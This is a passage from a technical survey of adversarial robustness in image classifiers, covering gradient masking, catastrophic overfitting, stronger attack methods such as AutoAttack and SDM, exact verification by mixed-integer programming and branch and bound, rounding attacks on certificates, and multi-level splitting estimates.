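A single pixel can illustrate the degenerate case. Suppose the loss rises steadily as the pixel gets brighter, except in a tiny interval around its original value, where it falls. FGSM uses the slope inside that interval, so it darkens the pixel by the full budget and reaches the point with the lowest loss in the allowed range. Training can produce this local reversal because the same weights determine both the network's predictions and the gradients that the attack follows.

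Tramèr and colleagues found signs that adversarial training had weakened the training attack itself in Inception v3, a classifier of ImageNet photographs. The network had been trained against a one-step attack that pushes each image towards its least likely class. This attack reached on average 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary version of the network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was larger in the trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10), so the loss had not simply become flat. The one-step perturbations had become so weak that even undefended networks easily classified the resulting images.

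Taking a small random step before computing the gradient moves the attack out of the sharply curved part of the loss surface near the input. Tramèr and colleagues found that this made the one-step attack much stronger for the same budget. For training, they proposed taking some of the perturbations from other networks with fixed weights, so that the network being trained could not weaken them. A network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to its weights. But in a 2020 update to the paper, they reported that a newer attack, also computed on other networks, had lowered the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet network to 22% at a budget of 16/255.

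### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can also change from a robust solution to a degenerate one partway through training, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. The network then has high accuracy against the one-step attack used in training but almost none against PGD. This abrupt loss of robustness to stronger attacks differs from the robust overfitting described earlier, in which the network gradually loses robustness on new images.

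*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a run of plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data, while the network continued to resist FGSM. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights more often. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. FGSM had therefore stopped producing useful perturbations, and the network was in effect training on clean images.

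Pan also examined why training does not reverse the change. A running average of the weights, kept during training, stayed robust during the collapse. Moving in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. This is good evidence for the account by Tramèr and colleagues, since a robust network and a degenerate one had almost the same training loss, with no loss barrier between them.

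Pan proposes resetting the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best value. Pan added this rule to a one-step method that had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. None of the four runs with the rule collapsed, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, about the same as multi-step training with weight averaging (50.49%). In one run, raising the threshold from eight points to ten delayed the reset by one pass through the data and reduced final robust accuracy from 50.61% to 7.94%. The rule did not fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well. Four runs are also too few to show that the problem is solved.

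Other work looks at which images set off the collapse. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted each training batch into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct class, then doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training stayed stable when the high-confidence group had the larger budget but was prone to collapse when the low-confidence group had it. They suggest that the network starts to use patterns in the perturbation as a clue to the class. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly compares the collapse to backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network give a chosen answer. In a related result, Pan found that held-out images with the smallest margins tended to lose their robustness first.

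Many remedies now exist, and the best work well. According to *SORA* (2026), Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that random starts can prevent the collapse, and other methods vary the step size or reuse earlier perturbations. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained networks with more than twenty methods under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step method reached 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack in about two fifths of the time multi-step training took.

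Weak tests can miss a collapse, however. After the collapse that Pan recorded, three-step PGD still measured a robust accuracy of 86%. Even fifty steps may not be enough. Over three runs in the benchmark, ELLE, a method meant to keep the loss close to linear, averaged 47.19% under fifty-step PGD and 32.46% under AutoAttack, with standard deviations of 8.82 and 25.27 points. If two of the runs scored about the same as each other, the third must have scored about 37% under PGD and only 3% under AutoAttack.

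### The interval attack

Multi-step training avoids the worst of these problems, because bending the loss near the starting point does not stop an attack that recomputes the gradient after each step. The main evidence that PGD misses little on such networks came from Mądry and colleagues, who ran it from 100,000 random starts and found that the final losses were similar. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed that this evidence can be misleading.

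Wang and colleagues' interval attack uses information about a whole region instead of a single point. It computes two parallel linear functions, one below the network's output everywhere in the region and one above it. Their shared slope is called the interval gradient. For example, if the output for inputs *x* between 0 and 1 always lies between 2*x* and 2*x* + 3, the interval gradient is 2. The interval gradient smooths over small bumps in the loss that would send an ordinary gradient attack in the wrong direction. The bounds are always valid, but they become loose when the region is large.

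The attack therefore chooses the size of the region at every step. It starts with a small box around the current image and enlarges it until the bounds no longer rule out an error or the box reaches half the budget. Then it moves the image along the interval gradient and clips it back into the perturbation ball. If the network still classifies the image correctly after a fixed number of steps, the attack switches to ordinary PGD, starting from the new position. The interval gradient is used only to find a promising area, which PGD then searches more precisely.

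Wang and colleagues selected two images on which PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded. PGD found no adversarial example for either image from 100,000 random starts, and its final losses were closely clustered, as in the earlier test. The interval attack succeeded from more than 50,000 of 100,000 starts. By the formula above, if more than three in 100,000 random starts led PGD to an adversarial example, the chance of 100,000 straight failures would be below 5%. Tightly clustered losses therefore do not prove that an image is safe from attack, although two selected images cannot be used to estimate how common such cases are.

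The results on 1,024 test images give a better idea of frequency. The table lists the attack success rates for the three networks, all trained with PGD on MNIST with a budget of 0.3.

| Network | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Interval attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 39.2% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Five hidden layers | 34.4% | 32.2% | 44.4% |
| Convolutional network by Mądry and colleagues | 7.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% |

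Wang and colleagues report that the interval attack achieves an average relative improvement of 47% over PGD. This average includes a 38% improvement for the second network, but the rates in the table give 29%, which would lower the average to about 44%. On the first two networks, PGD had as much running time as the interval attack, so the gain there did not come from extra computation.

Only the third network resists attack well, and the PGD baseline for it seems weak. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network with twenty restarts, it misclassified 10.7% of all test images. The interval attack reached a similar 11.6%, although the two papers may not count errors in the same way. Restarts alone may find most of what the interval attack found on this network. MNIST may also be an unusually hard case for gradient attacks, because this network's threshold filters pass no gradient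 for pixels below the threshold.

Training on the interval attack is slow because the bounds take a long time to compute. On a small network, Wang and colleagues needed about 15.5 hours to reach 80% robust accuracy, 47 times as long as with PGD.

### Stronger searches on the same networks

Most evaluations now strengthen the search with methods that need less compute. Liu and colleagues compared several of these, including their own attack, SDM, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They attacked four ResNet-34 networks, one trained with plain PGD training and three with the variants MART, HAT and LOAT. The table lists robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

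| Attack | Plain PGD training | MART | HAT | LOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 500 steps | 43.45% | 51.53% | 53.09% | 54.90% |
| APGD, 10 runs of 50 steps | 42.72% | 50.63% | 52.34% | 54.04% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 500 steps | 43.72% | 46.30% | 49.37% | 50.72% |
| SDM, 500 steps | 41.21% | 45.57% | 47.08% | 48.96% |
| AutoAttack | 41.30% | 44.90% | 46.76% | 48.61% |
| AutoAttack with SDM in place of APGD | 40.98% | 44.65% | 46.22% | 48.20% |

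**Restarts.** Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that starts with large steps. When progress stalls, it reduces the step size and continues from the best point so far. The table compares ten short APGD runs with one long PGD run of the same total length. Restarts and adaptive steps together lowered robust accuracy by only 0.7 to 0.9 points, so the choice of starting point was a minor problem on these networks.

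The Carlini–Wagner attack uses a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. It lowered the measured robustness of the three variants by 3.7 to 5.2 points compared with PGD, but was slightly weaker on the network trained with plain PGD. On that network, PGD alone succeeded on 1.84% of test images and Carlini–Wagner alone on 1.57%. Counting an image as robust only if it resisted both attacks would give a robust accuracy of 41.88%, close to the AutoAttack figure. PGD was also stronger on the MART network under a Euclidean budget of 1.0, where it succeeded on 60.42% of images and Carlini–Wagner on 48.60%.

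A new training method can appear to improve robustness just by making adversarial examples harder for one loss to find, even if as many images still have them. Zhao and colleagues propose a one-step method that gives low-confidence images a smaller perturbation budget. It reached 59.33% accuracy under fifty-step PGD, almost four points more than the earlier method TDAT. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack it scored 49.86%, slightly less than TDAT's 49.99%, and under AutoAttack the two were practically equal at 48.08% and 48.06%. They attribute the difference to the attacks' objectives, since PGD pushes an image away from its class while Carlini–Wagner pushes it toward the easiest wrong class.

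A targeted attack tries the wrong classes one at a time. Each run raises the score of one chosen class relative to the correct class, and misclassification into any wrong class counts as a success. This helps when targeting the wrong class with the highest initial score fails but targeting a less likely class works. With ten classes, trying every wrong class takes nine runs.

**AutoAttack.** Croce and Hein introduced this fixed set of attacks in 2020 so that testers would not have to tune an attack to each defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

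- APGD with the cross-entropy loss and no target class.
- Targeted APGD with a loss that divides the margin by the spread of the highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change this loss, so a network cannot flatten it just by producing large scores.
- Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses from the correct class to another one.
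- Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients.

The attacks run in this order, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. In the table, robust accuracy is lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, by 2.2 points for the network with plain PGD training and by 6.3 to 6.6 points for the variants. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have overestimated how much the variants improve on plain training.

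The drops were often much larger for older defences of all kinds. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Croce and Hein tested 49 published defences and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

On recent adversarially trained networks, the APGD attacks account for nearly all of the drop in robust accuracy. For Pan's networks, FAB and Square Attack lowered it by at most another 0.02 points. Square Attack is still a useful check for gradient masking. It has less information than the gradient attacks, so it should normally be weaker, and a tester should suspect masking if it does better. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies this check to its own defence and finds Square Attack the weakest of the four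 attacks. The check cannot exclude every kind of masking, since random patches would be very unlikely to find the narrow ramp described earlier.

Liu and colleagues designed SDM (Sequential Difference Maximization) for the case in their example, where an attack takes probability away from the correct class but spreads it over many wrong ones. The first stage lowers the probability of the correct class. Each later stage starts from the previous result and widens the gap between the strongest wrong class and the correct one. It also lowers the probability of the class whose rank matches the stage number, from second in stage two to fifth in stage five, so that probability gathers in one wrong class. The cycle then repeats, and a 500-step attack has four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps in each stage.

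SDM lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points compared with APGD on the network trained with plain PGD, and by 5.1 to 5.3 points on those trained with variants. But AutoAttack already contains a targeted attack that avoids much of the same problem. SDM alone was 0.1 points stronger than AutoAttack on the first network and 0.3 to 0.7 points weaker on the others, using 15–20% of the compute. Replacing APGD with SDM in AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by another 0.3 to 0.5 points. SDM is clearly an improvement as a test that needs less compute, but it revealed few new weaknesses.

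### How much weak search explains

Pan and Yao's benchmark can be used to estimate how many known failures an attack misses when it is only as strong as the one used in training. For CIFAR-10 networks with multi-step training and weight averaging, accuracy changed as follows.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 82.36% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 55.05% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 54.17% |
| AutoAttack | 50.49% |
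| CR, another strong attack | 50.51% |

AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 31.9 points, and ten-step PGD accounts for 27.3 of them, or 86%. Without weight averaging, the share is 90%. Both are close to the nine tenths estimated earlier for the 2017 CIFAR-10 network. For the one-step method by Zhao and colleagues, the share is only 64%, so weak search matters much more there.

The ten-step attack misses these failures mainly because of its loss function and because it doesn't target specific wrong classes. Running it for five times as many steps found less than one additional percentage point of failures, while AutoAttack found 3.7 more. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that shortening AutoAttack by leaving out FAB and cutting steps from 100 to 40 raised measured robust accuracy by only about half a point.

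It is harder to say how much AutoAttack misses, but a larger search has found little. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested sets of attacks with many restarts and targeted runs on 30 defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images for each. It used 17 of the networks to choose the attacks and the other 13 to test them. Under the max norm, the largest set, with 12,000 passes through the network per image, fell an average of 0.2 points short of AutoAttack on the 13 test networks. Increasing the search from 4,000 to 12,000 passes lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any of the 30 networks.

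Under the Euclidean norm, the larger search beat AutoAttack by 1.5 points on average, and one ImageNet network's accuracy under attack fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. However, none of the 13 test networks had been trained against Euclidean attacks. On the five CIFAR-10 networks that had been (one of them against two other norms as well), the larger search did no better than AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore seems least reliable under a norm that the network was not trained for.

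For well-trained CIFAR-10 networks tested under the norm used in training, a ten-step attack misses roughly 10–15% of the known failures, and the best recent additions to AutoAttack increase the known total by only about 1%. The training attack can easily find most known failures, so better search during training could directly correct only a minority of them. These figures exclude adversarial examples that all these attacks miss, which only an exact search can count. Because the attacks rely on similar gradients, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that few such examples exist.

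## Exact search for the remaining adversarial examples

On small networks, a complete verifier can count the adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. It divides the perturbation ball around an image into parts and checks every one. This works because most image networks use ReLUs, which make them much simpler locally than as a whole.

### Linear pieces

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, *z*), so it is off when its input *z* is negative and on when *z* is positive, when it passes *z* through unchanged. With the on/off pattern of all the units fixed, the network only multiplies by weights and adds, so it is linear. The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides, because each unit contributes one linear inequality. The input space is therefore divided into many polytopes, and the network computes a different linear function on each.

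Standard software can find the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction within one linear piece of a ReLU network. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, point out that this problem is a linear program under the max norm and a convex quadratic program under the Euclidean norm. Searching every piece is difficult because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the size of the network.

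A gradient describes the network only on the linear piece that contains the current image. Yu and Gao (2024) explain in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* that a step into another piece relies on a slope that may no longer apply there.

### The mixed-integer encoding

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the search into a standard optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's input *z* always lies between *l* and *u* inside the ball, with *l* negative and *u* positive. Its output *y* = max(0, *z*) is then equivalent to four linear constraints and a variable *a* that is either 0 (off) or 1 (on):

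$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge z,\qquad y \le u\,a,\qquad y \le z - l\,(1-a)$$

If *a* = 0, the first and third constraints force *y* to be 0. If *a* = 1, the second and fourth force *y* to equal *z*. The solver searches for a perturbation within the budget that satisfies these constraints for every unit and gives a wrong class the highest score. If it proves that none exists, the image is robust.

A network with one ReLU is small enough to solve by hand. Let the attacker control a single number *t* between −1 and 1, the perturbation as a share of the budget, and let the margin be

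$$M(t) = 1 - 0.5\,t - 4\max(0,\,-t-0.5)$$

The unit's input is *z* = −*t* − 0.5, so *l* = −1.5 and *u* = 0.5. There are two cases:

- With *a* = 0, *t* must be at least −0.5. The margin is 1 − 0.5*t*, which is lowest at *t* = 1, where it is 0.5. This part is safe.
- With *a* = 1, *t* must be at most −0.5. The margin is 3 + 3.5*t*, which falls to −0.5 at *t* = −1. This is an adversarial example.

If PGD started from the unperturbed image, it would move towards *t* = 1 and stop there, with the prediction still correct. A random start leads to the adversarial example only if it falls below −0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. The exact search finds the adversarial example by solving two linear problems.

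### Removing most of the binary variables

Trying every combination of on and off is infeasible with thousands of units, but most units cannot change state inside a small ball. If *u* is at most 0, the unit is always off, and if *l* is at least 0, it is always on, so neither kind of unit needs a binary variable. In the example, an attacker limited to 40% of the budget could move *z* only between −0.9 and −0.1, so the unit would always be off and there would be a single linear problem to solve.

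The verifier therefore needs good bounds on each unit's input. Interval arithmetic computes bounds quickly. For an upper bound, it takes the highest value of every incoming signal with a positive weight and the lowest value of every one with a negative weight. These bounds become too loose in deeper layers, because the signals usually cannot all reach these extremes at once. Tjeng and colleagues tightened the bounds with linear programming, which is slower, but only for units that interval arithmetic had not settled. They also dropped any class whose highest possible score was below another class's lowest.

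The training method affects how long exact search takes. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs, one trained with PGD and the other with certified training, which minimises a provable upper limit on the loss. The PGD-trained network had an average of 546 unsettled ReLUs and took an average of 136 seconds per image, compared with 121 ReLUs and 3.5 seconds for the other. A certified network with ten times as many ReLUs took 46 seconds, still less than the smaller PGD-trained network, so size alone doesn't reliably predict difficulty.

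### How much PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues used their solver to measure, for the first time, the exact error of an MNIST classifier under attack at a budget of 0.1. The error was 4.38%, whereas previously it was only known to lie between the 4.11% found by PGD and a proven upper limit of 5.82%. That network had certified training, but they also tested two PGD-trained networks. The table gives the share of all test images that each network gets wrong. Of the correctly classified images that an attack can break, the last column gives the share that only the exact search could break.

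| MNIST network | Budget | No attack | PGD | Exact search | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, PGD-trained | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional, PGD-trained | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 3–50% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
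| Convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

For the fully connected PGD-trained network, the solver determined whether each image was vulnerable. PGD had missed 71 of the 572 vulnerable images, even though the network was trained with a larger budget (0.15) than the one used in the test. The convolutional PGD-trained network was harder to check. The solver found 11 vulnerable images that PGD had missed, but reached its 20-minute limit on another 300. If all of those were vulnerable, PGD would have missed half of the vulnerable images.

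In the certified rows, PGD does worse as the budget grows. Each row is for a separately trained network, so the training budget changes along with the attack budget.

### Adversarial examples near the edge of the budget

Tjeng and colleagues then looked at which examples PGD misses. For the four certified networks in the table, they computed the size of the smallest successful perturbation for each vulnerable image and grouped the images by that size in intervals of 0.01. They counted how often PGD, run from a single random start, succeeded in each group.

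PGD nearly always succeeded when the smallest successful perturbation was small, but its success rate fell sharply as that perturbation approached the budget. For smallest perturbations of the same size, PGD did better against the network trained for the smaller budget, provided that the size was well below that budget.

Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of an adversarial example, the set of points from which the attack climbs to that example. They expect these basins to fill more of the ball when the smallest successful perturbation is small.

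The linear score from earlier suggests another reason. If all the weights have the same size and the smallest successful perturbation is half the budget, an attacker who moves every pixel by the full budget needs to get only 75% of the directions right. If the smallest successful perturbation is 95% of the budget, the attacker needs to get 97.5% right. PGD would get every direction right on a linear score, but it can get some wrong on a curved one, and far fewer mistakes are enough to make it fail in the second case.

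A network can therefore look robust under PGD only because its adversarial examples lie close to the edge of the budget. Tjeng and colleagues note that someone could deliberately train a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible near the edge, but they did not try this. Their estimates are coarse because they ran PGD once per image, and more restarts would have found more examples.

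Adversarial training might accidentally have a similar effect, because it penalises only the perturbations that PGD finds. This experiment cannot confirm that, since all four networks had certified training. Repeating the attack with a slightly larger perturbation budget is a precaution that takes little compute. If the smallest successful perturbation for an image is 0.099, PGD may fail at 0.1 but succeed at 0.12, so a sudden drop in robust accuracy just above the stated budget would be a warning sign.

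### Branch and bound

General-purpose solvers handle the remaining binary variables with a method called branch and bound, and most specialised verifiers now use versions of it designed for neural networks. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) showed that several earlier exact methods were special cases of branch and bound.

The method first replaces the exact problem with an easier one, in which *a* can be any number between 0 and 1. This allows a unit to output more than it really could, so the lowest margin in the easier problem is never above the true one. If this lower bound is positive, the whole region is safe and the verifier discards it. If it is negative, there may be an adversarial example, or the bound may be too loose. The verifier then picks a unit, splits the region into the part where the unit is on and the part where it is off, and computes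 a new bound for each. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this helps because the chosen ReLU is linear in each part and so needs no approximation.

For example, take the margin

$$M(t) = 0.3 - \max(0,\,t) + \max(0,\,2t)$$

with *t* between −1 and 1. It is never below 0.3. But the easier problem allows the first unit to output up to (*t* + 1)/2, which is 0.5 at *t* = 0, so the lower bound is −0.2 and the verifier raises a false alarm. It then splits the first unit. Where the unit is off, the margin is at least 0.3. Where it is on, the margin is 0.3 + *t*, which is again at least 0.3. The verifier discards both halves, and the proof is complete.

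In the worst case, the number of parts doubles with every additional unit. For the PGD-trained convolutional network, more than half of the images needed no splitting, but each of the hardest 1% needed more than 20,000 subproblems.

### Searching the pieces without a proof

An attacker needs only one adversarial example, not a proof that the rest of the ball is safe, so several attacks search only some of the linear pieces. Croce and Hein's attack picks random points near the best adversarial example so far, solves the quadratic program on the piece around each point, and keeps any smaller perturbation it finds. On two tiny MNIST networks, it found the smallest possible perturbation for all 50 test images. The strongest competing attack on each network found clearly larger perturbations for about 30% of them.

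Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, extended the method to networks with more than 2.8 million units. They attacked the MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues, allowing perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 2. PGD with 10,000 restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 53.6%, while the search over linear pieces reduced it to 3.2%.

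That network's weakness is not surprising, because it was trained against max-norm attacks and a Euclidean budget of 2 is enough to turn four black pixels white. The more important result is that PGD badly overestimated its robustness. The network's threshold filters, which block gradients, may partly explain this. On a network trained against Euclidean attacks, PGD was slightly stronger than the new search at the same budget (67.2% against 68.0%). On CIFAR-10, the new search was about as good as the best existing attack, but it took 150 hours for 500 images.

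Yu and Gao keep gradient descent but add a continuous variable for every ReLU that represents how far the unit is switched on. The attack follows the gradient of these variables as well as that of the pixels, and a penalty keeps the two consistent. This gives the attack some information about what would happen if a unit switched. On a small PGD-trained MNIST network with a budget of 0.2, it succeeded on 27.93% of images, compared with 4.92% for PGD. This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage, because each step took 17 times as long as a PGD step, and Yu and Gao tested only PGD and FGSM as baselines, not AutoAttack or any attack with a margin loss.

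*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2022) introduces a much harder test, BaB-Attack, which uses branch and bound to search for adversarial examples. A verifier normally splits the region with the worst bound first, which makes the search wide and shallow. BaB-Attack instead splits eight units at a time and keeps a sample of the resulting regions with the lowest bounds, so the search goes deeper quickly.

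It also collects perturbations that almost succeed. In some searches, it fixes the units that all these perturbations switch the same way. In others, it starts from one of the perturbations and varies only the units that differ among them. This leaves a much smaller problem for a mixed-integer solver.

Zhang and colleagues ran the search only on images that a leading verifier could not prove safe and that had survived AutoAttack and two kinds of targeted PGD, each with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps. The table covers the five networks whose training was at least partly adversarial. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

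| Network | Proved robust | Broken by standard attacks | Unresolved | Of these, broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 | 6 |

Only 27 images remain unresolved for network A, so the standard attacks had found at least 97% of its vulnerable images. For network E, 908 images remain unresolved, and the standard attacks may have found anywhere from 69% to almost all of the vulnerable images. BaB-Attack broke few of the unresolved images, which could mean that most are safe or that BaB-Attack also misses their adversarial examples.

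Zhang and colleagues tried six other attacks on the unresolved images. The most successful, a longer run of Square Attack, broke four images for network A and three for network B.

### The scale of complete verifiers today

Leading verifiers such as α,β-CROWN are still based on branch and bound, according to *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026). Much of the progress since 2017 has come from computing bounds for many parts at once on GPUs. Verifiers compete every year at VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on the sixth edition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organisers scheduled the seventh for July 2026 (Wooding, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, 2026).

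Tjeng and colleagues determined whether adversarial examples existed for all but 0.31% of the images they tested on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, but certified training had made that network unusually easy to verify. Exact results for adversarially trained networks mostly concern small models, and Zhang and colleagues state that BaB-Attack is not meant for large vision models.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) extends exact search to a different kind of budget, in which the attacker can change a few pixels by any amount. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels. FocusBranch avoids checking them one by one. It tries to prove robustness for a large group of sets together, and splits the group only if the proof fails.

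Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With a budget of five pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, averaging 75 and 151 seconds respectively. The strongest earlier verifier reached 42.5% and 61.4%. The networks and images in these tests were small.

### Certified training and its cost

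The upper limit that certified training minimises usually comes from the same kind of bounds that verifiers use. If this limit is low enough for an image, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction for that image.

Certified training reduces accuracy, and the loss is much greater at larger budgets. For the two MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLUs, it doubled the error on clean images from 0.96% to 1.89% at a budget of 0.1. The certified CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained for the usual budget of 8/255, classified only 27% of images correctly when they were clean and between 22.4% and 22.7% under attack. The PGD-trained network by Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% correctly when clean and 45.8% under attack, although nobody has proved the second figure.

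These certified networks date from around 2018, and later methods try to reduce their drawbacks. For example, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) trains networks on a mix of the adversarial loss and a provable upper limit on the loss, then checks them with branch and bound.

An image that a verifier fails to certify may still be robust. Incomplete verifiers compute a bound without splitting the problem into cases, and this bound can be very loose for networks that were not trained for such verifiers. Tjeng and colleagues found that on small, ordinarily trained MNIST networks, the best certified radius was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

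### One certificate per image

A certificate applies to a single image, under one norm and up to one distance. A certified accuracy of 95% on a test set means that a verifier certified 95% of the images in it. This figure is a reasonable estimate for new images from the same source, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular new image is robust. The blind-spot attack could therefore succeed on rescaled digits without contradicting any certificate.

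A verifier can certify new images as they arrive, but someone has to decide what the system should do when the verifier fails to certify one. A certificate also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. If the network misclassifies the original image, the certificate only proves that it will make the same mistake throughout the ball.

### Rounding errors

Proofs of robustness usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that an attacker can exploit the difference. For a linear classifier with two classes, weights *w* and constant *b*, the exact certified radius under the Euclidean norm is the distance to the decision boundary:

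$$R = \frac{|w\cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}$$

If rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large, there may be an adversarial example just inside it. Jin and colleagues move the image straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then try many nearby points that differ only in their last digits. PGD would be very unlikely to find such an example, because the computed radius can differ from the true one by as little as a digit in the thirteenth decimal place.

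When they measured the size of the perturbation with ordinary computer arithmetic, the attack succeeded on more than half of the images for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear MNIST classifier and up to 15% for a neural network certified by a prominent verifier. Some of these successes depend on rounding in the measurement. When they instead used a guaranteed upper limit on the perturbation's size, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

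Most of these violations are probably too small to matter in practice, since an example just inside the radius is hardly more dangerous than one just outside. But the size of the errors varies with the model and the data, so a fixed safety margin does not guarantee robustness. In some cases the attack still worked after Jin and colleagues had reduced the radius by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic instead, in which the program stores every number as a lower and an upper limit, rounds both outwards after each operation, and reports the lower limit of the radius.

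## Measuring the size, shape and overlap of vulnerable regions

Even with exact search, robust accuracy shows only whether a vulnerable region exists around an image. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image. Its robust accuracy would be zero, the same as with no defence. That score is fair if the attacker can compute one of the remaining perturbations. But it doesn't show how much of each ball the defence made safe, or whether the same perturbations would fool another network, which matters to an attacker without access to the target network.

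### Multi-level splitting

The simplest measure of size is the share of the perturbation ball in which the prediction is wrong. This share equals the chance that uniform random noise causes an error. For the linear score described earlier, it is about 1 in 10¹⁹, far too small to measure by drawing random perturbations and counting the errors.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate such shares with multi-level splitting, a method that Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for a problem in particle physics. It breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of fairly likely ones. An error occurs when the margin *M* falls to zero, so the method sets a series of falling levels *m*₁ > *m*₂ > … that ends at zero. With three levels,

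$$P(M\le 0) = P(M\le m_1)\; P(M\le m_2 \mid M\le m_1)\; P(M\le 0 \mid M\le m_2)$$

The program chooses the levels as it goes, so that a fixed share of the samples, say 10%, passes each one. Suppose it uses 1,000 samples:

1. It draws 1,000 random perturbations from the ball. The 100 lowest margins are all 4 or less, so the first level is 4 and the first factor is 0.1.
2. It throws away the other 900 and copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Each copy then takes many small random steps, and the program rejects any step that leaves the ball or raises the margin above 4. The 100 lowest margins are now 1.5 or less, so the second factor is also 0.1.
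3. It repeats this with 1.5 as the limit. This time 250 of the 1,000 samples have a margin of zero or less, so the last factor is 0.25.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0025, and the last 250 samples are themselves adversarial examples.

Plain sampling could easily measure an event this common, but it becomes impractical for the rarer events that more levels can reach. Twenty levels with a factor of 0.1 each reach a probability of 10⁻²⁰. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 random steps per level, which are typical settings for Webb and colleagues, this takes about 200 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need about 10²⁰ runs to find one error.

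If the ball contains no adversarial examples, the program would never stop lowering the level. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, and report zero. In one experiment the threshold was *e*⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

### Region sizes in trained networks

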